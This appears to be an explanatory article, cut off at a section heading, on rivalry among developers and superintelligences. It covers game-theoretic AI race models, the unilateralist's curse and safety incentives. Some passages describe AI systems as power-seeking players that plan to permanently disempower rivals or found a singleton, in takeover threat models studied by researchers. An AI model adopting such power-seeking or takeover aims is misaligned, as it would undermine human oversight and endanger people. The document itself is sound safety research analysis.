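# Risk-taking, conquest and stability when power is spread among advanced intelligences

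## What does it mean for power to be spread among advanced intelligences?

In a multipolar world, several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest, whereas in a unipolar world one actor is far stronger than every other. Scholars of international relations developed these terms to describe states, and they have long disagreed about which arrangement keeps the peace. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, were among those who thought a system with many powers was safer than one with two.

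Writers on artificial intelligence adopted these terms when they began to ask how many superintelligences to expect. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a single such system, or a single government that commands one, becomes dominant, the future depends largely on what that actor wants. If several such actors emerge together, the future also depends on how they treat one another and what each was willing to risk to gain power.

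The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats "unipolar" and "multipolar" as ends of a spectrum. One superintelligent system under one global authority is at the unipolar end, and a loose network of AI agents, people and institutions is at the multipolar end. Most arrangements people have imagined fall somewhere in between. A handful of governments, each with its own nationalised AI project, would be in the middle.

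### Singletons and decisive leads

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme unipolar case a "singleton", a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member.

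This condition is stricter than unipolarity. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, yet it failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998.

A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom says it could also be a moral code with no ruler, if the code's followers favoured one another strongly enough that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. A singleton may contain huge numbers of agents with different goals, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which the parties' individually sensible choices together produce a result nobody wanted.

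So polarity is the number of decision-makers, and the number of machines may be a poor guide to it. A million AI systems that answer to one authority count as one power. Katja Grace (2014) describes the reverse case in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Copies of one AI could together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

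That book is also the usual source for the term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all the others and keep that position. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry says that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. A state with a few hundred nuclear warheads, for example, can ruin its rivals without being able to rule them. What is needed for domination also changes over time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

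Bostrom treats having such a lead and using it to found a singleton as separate questions. According to Grace's summary, he thought a superintelligence was more likely than a human group to use its lead this way. How big a head start an actor would need is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI would gain a decisive lead, because AI that automates AI research would keep widening even a small head start.

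### Who the powers are

This literature covers three kinds of actors, each with different things to lose: firms that build AI, states that back or control those firms, and AI systems that act on their own goals.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms. Each chooses its development speed at every moment, from a pause to a full sprint, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, whose self-interest they take to be survival, prosperity and position in the international system. A state that loses to a bitter rival faces subordination, which is worse than a firm's poor quarterly profits. They grant that the world has more than two powers, but they model only two because so few places have the computing power and the talent.

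*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, treats the AI systems themselves as the players. It assumes the systems plan strategically, seek power and improve themselves, and it defines a successful attack as one that permanently disempowers its target. Humans make no moves in this game, but appear as possible coalition partners or as people who live where the fighting is.

Most formal models of rivalry are about firms and states, and applying their results to AI systems is not a very secure inference. A modeller can say roughly what bankruptcy means to a firm, but what an AI system would accept as compensation for a one-in-ten chance of its own destruction depends on goals nobody has yet written down. Changing the assumption about that compensation can reverse a model's result.

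Experiments with today's AI models close only part of this gap. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has AI models play companies in a race game, and *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts models in roles such as defence minister. Both show how a model chooses in a role someone else wrote for it. An AI with its own position to defend might choose differently.

The lines between the three kinds can also blur as a race goes on. Governments that see superintelligence coming may want to monitor the leading projects or take them over, as Bostrom expected. If a firm leaves more and more decisions to its AI systems, it eventually becomes hard to say whether the player is the firm or the systems.

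### Two questions and four bad outcomes

Discussions of "multipolar risk" often conflate two questions. The first is whether rivalry pushes actors to take risks while they are still building advanced AI. The second is whether these actors stay at peace once several of them are established. Either problem can occur without the other. A reckless race might produce a single winner, leaving no balance of power to worry about. Several careful developers might produce safe, obedient superintelligences, whose owners then go to war over a strait or an island.

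The later question needs its own analysis. *Superintelligence 17*, which summarises Bostrom's chapter on worlds where no single agent takes over, points out that forecasting such a world requires an account of how the agents interact, which is mostly unnecessary when forecasting a singleton.

The word "unstable" causes similar trouble, because it can refer to at least four things.

One danger is an accident that can harm everybody. Somebody cuts corners, and a system causes damage or escapes control. Models differ on who bears the loss. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the disaster ruins both firms, whereas in the game from *Humans Are More Diverse* a failure wipes out the earnings of the company that took the risk and leaves its rival unharmed. This changes the incentives a good deal, because a firm whose accident would also ruin its competitors bears only part of the damage it might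 do.

War is a different failure because it requires a decision to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer, on balance, a world with several superintelligences, but they concede that a long, inconclusive conflict among these systems could kill off humanity as a "civilian casualty", even if many of them cared about humanity's interests.

Writers disagree about whether conquest by a single power counts as instability. For Deutsch and Singer, a system of states is stable only if no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive and large-scale war does not occur, so a quick and bloodless conquest would still end the system's stability. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable once it has formed.

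The last outcome is gradual, might not happen at any particular time, and requires no war or accident. Competitors give up the things they value, bit by bit, because rivals who do without those things get ahead. Bostrom lists evolutionary pressure towards "radically dystopian outcomes" among the problems that a singleton could solve, along with a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everybody hoped to share. *Superintelligence 17* describes a simple version of the mechanism. If AI systems can copy themselves and each new copy draws on a common pool of resources, the population grows until those resources run short, because selection favours whatever reproduces most.

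### Cautious or fast: two small games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea here is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which one they will end up in. An equilibrium can also be bad for the players, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game.

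That game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners each gain by testifying against the other, whatever the other does. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be cautious or fast. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 2 from caution and 3 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 0 from caution and 1 from speed. A therefore does better with speed whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is for both to go fast and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get from joint caution. Telling them that joint caution is better will not help, since they already know it.

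Cobben and colleagues give a version with weapons, in which a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones while a rival state makes the same decision. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival holds back, and the worst is to hold back while the rival accelerates. If both accelerate, both are clearly worse off than if both accept limits.

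The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. The one change from the last table is that being the only fast developer is now worth less than joint caution.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A now does best by being cautious too, for 3 against 2. If B is fast, A should still go fast, for 1 against 0. Joint caution is an equilibrium and so is the joint sprint, which is worse for both. (There is a third, in which each side tosses a fair coin, but the slightest change in either side's confidence upsets it.)

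The outcome depends on trust. With these numbers, A should be cautious if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be cautious. If the payoff for being the only cautious one drops from 0 to, say, −4, A needs to be more than five-sixths sure. Mutual caution is still an equilibrium and neither side has become greedier, but much less suspicion is now enough to make A abandon caution.

Researchers disagree about which game fits the race to build advanced AI. Cobben and colleagues match races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues cite two earlier works, by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that instead call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, because they hold that racing raises the risk of great-power war and loss of control for everyone. The facts of a situation alone rarely determine which game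 fits it. When Cobben and colleagues had an AI model sort 604 strategic risks from a public catalogue into six standard games, each risk fitted three of them on average.

Some races may not start out as dilemmas. In the company game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses, two unsafe companies earn 2 each per round, while two safe companies earn 1 each. When an unsafe company faces a safe one, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. In any single round, each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, and both earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because each unsafe round adds to the chance that a company loses everything. Two companies that are always safe can expect 59 each, while two that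 are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. If the risk of ruin is below about 13 percent, the unsafe pair does better than the safe pair, counting only their own payoffs.

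## Why would a rival take risks it would rather avoid?

The developers in the small games above could only be cautious or fast. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose any level of caution between those extremes and calculated how much caution teams would keep when competing. Several later models of AI races extend theirs.

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents talent, money and whatever else helps it build AI quickly. Capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. If s is the winner's safety level, that AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

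A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Full precautions always lower a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ = 0.5, a team with no ability that drops its precautions scores 0 and beats the most able team with full precautions, which scores −0.5. If µ = 5, differences in ability are usually large enough that dropping precautions doesn't change the winner.

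With these payoffs, a team might accept a danger it dislikes. Suppose it can either let a rival win safely, which is worth 1 − e, or win itself with a chance r of disaster, which is worth 1 − r. It prefers to win whenever r is smaller than e. If its enmity, e, is 0.4, it would accept up to a 40% chance of disaster. If it also suspects that the rival has only an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, letting the rival win is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the team would accept up to a 52% chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contains a similar judgement that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

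### How much safety a team gives up

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, knowing what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, the task is to find one safety level s that no team would want to leave if all the others chose it. When everyone chooses s, each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

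Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. (With probability ε/µ, its capability is within ε of the top of the range, so the extra ε guarantees a win. All the other cases together still contribute about 1/n to its chance of winning.) Winning is worth s to this team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of se. The expected gain from lowering safety is therefore ε × se/µ.

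The cost comes from the races it would have won anyway. Those make up 1/n of the total, and each is now riskier by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more and every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With e = 1 and µ = 0.5, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% risk. Five teams each choose 0.1, for a risk of 90%. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to 50% and 80%.

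In this calculation, the number of teams affects only the expected harm from a team's own carelessness. A team with four rivals expects to lose four races in five, and its carelessness does no damage when it loses. So it has less reason to be careful, but it gains as much from a little extra speed as it would with fewer rivals.

The result is bad for the teams themselves. With two teams and e = 1, each wins half the time and a quarter of those wins are safe, so each team's expected payoff is 0.125. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5. Neither team can bring that about alone, because a single team that becomes careful mostly raises the other's chance of winning.

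### What the teams know about one another

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A weak team wins only when all the others are weaker, so it rarely benefits from its own precautions. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a level of precaution s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1, and any team with x above k takes full precautions.

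If every team knows everything, the outcome depends on the lead, Δ, that the best team has over the second. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, and there the second team stops chasing. So with an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can keep only 30% safety without being chased, and one who is a full point ahead can take complete precautions.

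Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

- If teams know only their own capability, it is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
- If all capabilities are public, it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. Otherwise, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to that.

The table applies the formulas to six cases.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all are public |
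|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. In the fourth row, two teams that know nothing both choose full safety. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its lead is less than one point, which happens in three races out of four. Armstrong and his co-authors call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing.

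Lower enmity always reduces the risk unless it is already zero, but the size of the reduction varies widely. In the first and third rows, reducing e from 1 to 0.2 removes the whole 75% risk when teams know nothing, but only 11 percentage points of it when each team knows its own capability. When teams know their own capability, their scores bunch together, so a weak team that becomes slightly more careful loses its place to a rival that is nearly as careless. The weak team therefore gains little from caution, even if it hardly minds who wins.

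The last two rows are an exception to the rule that more rivals mean more danger. When teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Each team is more willing to cut corners when there are five, because the capability below which it does so rises from 1.5 to 3. But the most capable team wins, so the winner will have cut corners only if every team is below that line. The chance of this is 0.3², or 9%, for two teams and 0.6⁵, or about 8%, for five. When all the teams are below the line, the best of five also tends to be closer to it than the best of two, and its average risk is one in six instead of one in three.

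This exception is narrow. If the same five teams knew one another's capabilities, the added rivals would raise the risk from 9.7% to 22%. With ten teams that know only their own capabilities, the line moves above the top of the range, so even the most capable team cuts corners, and the risk is 17%.

### Luck, secrecy and openness

In the 2013 race, the higher score always wins, so it can be worth accepting a lot of danger to gain a tiny lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, using a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is zero, each state has an even chance of winning whatever either does. As decisiveness grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win and the model reproduces the earlier results.

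Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends on how much luck affects who wins. In the case Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of each state's strength is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When luck plays a larger part, two close rivals that know each other's strength gain little from cutting corners and both cut fewer, whereas states that know only their own strength adjust more slowly. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu's team expects it to be low while researchers are still unsure what works, and to rise as progress becomes predictable.

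Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. If both sides' precautions affect the overall risk equally, and neither side knows its capability, states with an enmity of 1 choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's counted. Each state has less reason to be careful because part of the benefit of its care now depends on who wins, and part of the damage from its carelessness falls on others.

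Emery-Xu and colleagues draw their evidence from history. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look improbable, but he and some colleagues remained worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that development took priority over safety partly because the United States did not know that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In another case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of missiles rolling out of factories "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The missile race fits the theory only loosely, because the number of missiles shows that the United States hurried but is little evidence that it dropped precautions.

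Knowing how strong a rival is differs from having its capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an idealised group of labs that publishes every capability finding immediately. No lab can get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In the 2013 model, a tie between rivals is the most dangerous position because being slightly faster wins everything. Full publication also produces a tie, but it removes the reward for being slightly faster. Gan concedes that actual releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

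### The laggard's gamble

In the cases so far, dropping precautions always made a team faster. A team that is behind may also be tempted by a plan that usually fails and on average sets it further back, but occasionally puts it in the lead.

Suppose two players have 100 and 60, and whoever finishes with more takes the whole prize. The poorer player can bet any amount, with a 40% chance of doubling it and a 60% chance of losing it. The bet returns an average of 0.8 per unit staked, so a player who only wanted to maximise average wealth would refuse it. But a player who stays at 60 is certain to lose the contest. Staking everything lowers the player's average wealth from 60 to 48, but it gives a 40% chance of finishing with 120 and winning. Rtischev (2008), in *Gakushuin Economic Papers*, compares contests of this kind with plain wealth maximisation.

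The gamble is attractive to the laggard because, under this prize, finishing with 0 is no worse than finishing with 60. For the leader, though, a wider spread of outcomes mostly adds ways to lose.

The leader can counter this by also staking 60 on the same draw. The leader and the laggard then finish with either 160 and 120 or 40 and 0, so the leader wins in both cases. The laggard therefore needs a gamble that the leader has not also made.

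Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, develops this into a theory of research races. Two firms with fixed budgets repeatedly choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same line, they succeed or fail together, and if they choose different lines, their results are independent. A leader that is well ahead has more to lose from being caught than to gain from a longer lead, so it wants to copy the follower, while the follower wants to be different. When one line is slightly more promising, the leader more often chooses that line and the follower more often chooses the other. The follower gives up expected progress to be different, and on average falls further behind.

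This result does not hold if one line of research is much better, because both firms then take it. Cabral also suspects that having more than two competitors would complicate matters, as it does in sailing, where the leader can copy one rival's course but not a whole fleet's.

In other economic models, too, the competitor who is behind tends to take more risk. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, show that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average.

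Players may take losing gambles even when nobody starts behind. In *Gambling in contests*, Seel and Strack (2013) study players who each privately watch their own fortune move at random and decide when to stop. A player whose fortune reaches zero is bankrupt, and the player with the highest fortune at the end wins everything. Players keep going even when the game loses money on average, because a player who stops early will probably lose to someone who did not. Expected losses are greatest when the odds are moderately bad, plausibly because players lose little when the odds are only slightly bad and stop when they are terrible. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) describe both the pervasive risk-taking and this pattern of losses as robust predictions of later theory.

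A rival can also be so far behind that it has little reason to take extra risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, two states decide when to deploy a technology that could harm them both. The follower cuts corners on safety if the two are bitter enemies and its capability is close to the leader's. If the hostility is only moderate, or the follower is weak, it holds off unless it catches up. So between bitter, well-matched rivals, a tie can be safer than a small gap, the reverse of what the 2013 model implies. Studies of athletes give some support to the idea that competitors far behind take fewer risks. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) found that weightlifters attempted riskier weights as they dropped from first place to sixth and less risky ones further down, though *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage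 in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no extra risk-taking by professional teams that were behind.

Most of these contests differ from an AI race in one important respect, which is that a failed gamble hurts only the gambler. A laggard whose failure could destroy everybody has something left to lose, namely the 1 − e it would get if the leader won safely. Suppose a gamble gives it a chance q of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader wins as before. Taking the gamble pays if

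qe > d(1 − e).

At an enmity of 0.2, the laggard accepts a chance of disaster up to a quarter of its chance of winning. At 0.5, it accepts a chance of disaster as high as its chance of winning, and at 0.9, one up to nine times as high, so it would run a 45% risk of disaster for a 5% chance to win. A common danger can deter a laggard that could tolerate the leader's victory, but it has little effect on one that finds that victory intolerable.

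### One misjudgement is enough

Risk can grow with the number of actors even when none of them is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a particular step alone, and each judges independently whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, and each member has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

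The chance that at least one actor makes a fatal misjudgement grows quickly with the number of actors. If each has a 5% chance, the combined chance is about 10% for two actors, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty. Bostrom and his co-authors give an example in which a step has a true value of −1 and people's estimates of it typically err by about 1 in either direction. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, and in a group of four the chance that at least one person does so is about half.

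The problem arises because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody in this example is biased. The more people there are, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat may be an example of this. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and vowed to tell no one. Others may well have made the same discovery and kept quiet too. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat did harm, but they have no doubt that Thomas Austin did when he released rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting.

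In the 2013 race model, reducing enmity to zero makes the race perfectly safe when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. That remedy doesn't work here, because there was no enmity to begin with. Anyone's mistake also matters here, whereas only the winner's matters in the race.

The 40% figure depends on the errors being independent, and among AI developers they probably would not be, because developers read the same papers and may trust the same safety tests. If all ten always err together, the risk stays at 5%. If a shared flaw misleads all of them 3% of the time, and each developer's own mistakes make up the rest of its 5%, the chance that at least one errs is about 21%. Shared errors therefore lower the chance that any developer errs, but when a shared error does occur, no developer is left to object because all of them have made it.

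Dependence can also raise the combined chance of a mistake. If the actors' mistakes never coincided, ten chances of 5% would add up to 50%. Cabral's laggard chooses a line of research because the leader has not, which makes their mistakes less likely to coincide. Rivalry may also raise each actor's 5% chance. A developer that sees a competitor prepare to take the step has a new reason to believe the step is safe, or at least that waiting is pointless.

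Actors who understand the situation can correct for it. Someone who finds that nine equally well-informed others have held back should treat this as evidence against going ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a person alone could act on any estimated benefit above 0, but in a group of two each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four only if it is above 1. The group could also pool its information or take a vote. These corrections are much easier among colleagues than among rivals, who have reason to hide what they know.

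One objection is that mavericks have often done good by ignoring everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the hopeless American position in Vietnam, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to dissent. Both replies are reasonable, but a simpler one for a step that could be fatal is that the gains from many good gambles can't make up for a bad one that nobody survives.

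The curse can also block beneficial actions. If an agreement needs every party's consent, the most pessimistic party decides whether it happens. A pact to slow AI development could fail this way if every major developer had to sign it.

### How far the assumptions carry the results

The race and the laggard's gamble both assume that the winner takes all of a fixed prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask what happens if developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. A loser who values the causes that receive the money then loses less, which in effect lowers enmity. If the winner gives away half, and everyone regards the gift as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. A leader who is 0.3 ahead can then maintain 48% safety instead of 30%. The effect disappears if the losers think the causes worthless.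 Bova, Müller and Harack acknowledge that the promise also has to bind a winner that might by then be strong enough to obstruct the courts.

Gan's calculations suggest how much the prize might matter. In a scenario with three labs, racing takes them through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The labs hurry because each wants the prize and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest for the prize before correcting for that ignored danger closes over 90% of the gap in risk. Averaging over both orders lowers the contest's share to 65%, or to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength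 of the contest so that the labs race as fast as that scenario supposes. The split therefore shows what would have to be true if labs raced that fast, and does not measure any actual lab.

In the 2013 race model, safety only slows a team down. That is too pessimistic if some precautions also make a better product, such as an AI that follows instructions reliably. The model can partly account for this by reducing how much precautions lower a team's score. If full precautions lower it by half a point instead of one, the effect is the same as doubling µ, and the risk for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 0.5 falls from 75% to 50%. If precautions don't lower the score at all, teams have no competitive reason to cut them.

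Making safety easier to achieve may not bring the full benefit, however. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when rivals are avoiding the most dangerous versions of a technology, making those versions safer can tempt them to go ahead, which cancels some of the improvement or even reverses it. In Gan's scenario, giving labs more time lowers the risk more than increasing their safety effort does. Making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed level, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs still rush.

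The teams in the 2013 model also choose their level of safety only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. A near-accident might make a leading lab more cautious, and a rival's announcement might make it less so. Repeated choices make threats and reassurance possible, which is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms adjust their speed at every moment. But repeated choices don't necessarily help a laggard's rivals, since a team that is running out of time has fewer chances to catch up by ordinary means.

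The most important assumption is the one behind enmity, that a disaster and a rival's victory are losses of comparable size. Teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions if enmity, e, is no more than µ/n. With five teams and µ = 0.5, this means a rival's success must seem at most a tenth as bad as a disaster. If the disaster would kill everyone, most company directors would presumably rate losing a market well below that. A government that expects to be conquered might put e close to 1. Some might put it above 1, preferring disaster to the other side's victory, a case that Armstrong and his co-authors leave out. Roussel and colleagues use the same scale from 0 to 1 for the size of the winner's advantage.

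Low enmity protects less reliably than this suggests. If those five teams have an enmity of 0.1 but each knows its own capability, the formula gives a 70% chance of disaster, or 39% if all capabilities are public. In the model, everyone also agrees on how dangerous a given level of safety is. But a developer that thinks the danger is small will hurry even if it would rather see its rival win than risk a catastrophe.

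## Can the fear of a shared disaster hold rivals back?

The 2013 race model may be too pessimistic because it gives teams a single choice and treats a disaster as no worse than total defeat. Several recent models drop one or both of these assumptions but still reach different conclusions about whether the fear of a shared disaster restrains anyone.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that each choose how fast their AI capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a sprint). A safety threshold represents how much AI capability existing safety research and institutions can handle. It also rises over time, at a fixed rate g above 0 but below 1.

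A disaster can happen at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays level or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because the capability a firm has already built remains dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α if it sprints while its rival stands still, and shrink at rate β if it stands still while its rival sprints. When both sprint, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β, which is positive because α is larger than β.

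Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always sprint. The pacing profile is named after the policy of advancing AI capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up, which several heads of AI firms endorsed in September 2026. Under this profile, two firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g. If they are level but above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless that would take too long to be worth it. If one firm is ahead, the follower sprints until it draws level, and the leader eventually slows down to let it, unless keeping its lead is worth more. Under pacing, the leader therefore gives up its lead before the follower gives up anything.

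### How dangerous racing has to be

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, and firms discount future profits at rate r. Two firms are exactly at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If they pace forever, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without any risk. Income that starts at 1 and grows at rate a is worth 1/(r − a), so pacing is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

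If both sprint, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a disaster may end them at any time. That possibility works like an extra discount of λ, so racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10, profits grow by 10% a year in a race and 5% a year under pacing. Pacing is then worthwhile if the hazard of racing is at least 5% a year.

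Below that cutoff, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so they would not want even an agreement to pace. Permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm can get at least the racing payoff by sprinting forever, whatever its rival does. This holds even at a hazard of 4% a year, which means a 33% chance of disaster within ten years, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

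Above 5%, both firms prefer joint pacing, but they may still end up racing. If a rival sprints forever, a firm that is level with it cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, since the rival alone will carry capabilities past the threshold. Only a firm that is ahead can help. Suppose the leader is at the threshold and keeps to speed g for a short time t before sprinting again. It avoids a risk of λt, but it ends up with (1 − g)t less capability, which lowers its profits by a fraction α(1 − g)t from then on. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if

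λ > (1 − g)α.

With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, this upper cutoff is 15% a year.

| Hazard of racing | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the firms can be stuck in a race that neither can stop alone. With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 20%, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profits to each firm and racing is worth 5, so each loses a quarter of its value in the race. The advantage of sprinting over slowing down can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead of a rival committed to racing gets 0.3448 by sprinting at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival draws level.

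A late start can also rule out pacing. With the same figures, two firms that are level and already above the threshold will wait for safety to catch up only if that would take no more than about 2.3 years. Otherwise they keep sprinting, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 2% and 6%. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a sprinting firm. This is plausibly because the firms then never get far enough ahead of safety to be in much danger.

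### Threats, turns and limits on the danger

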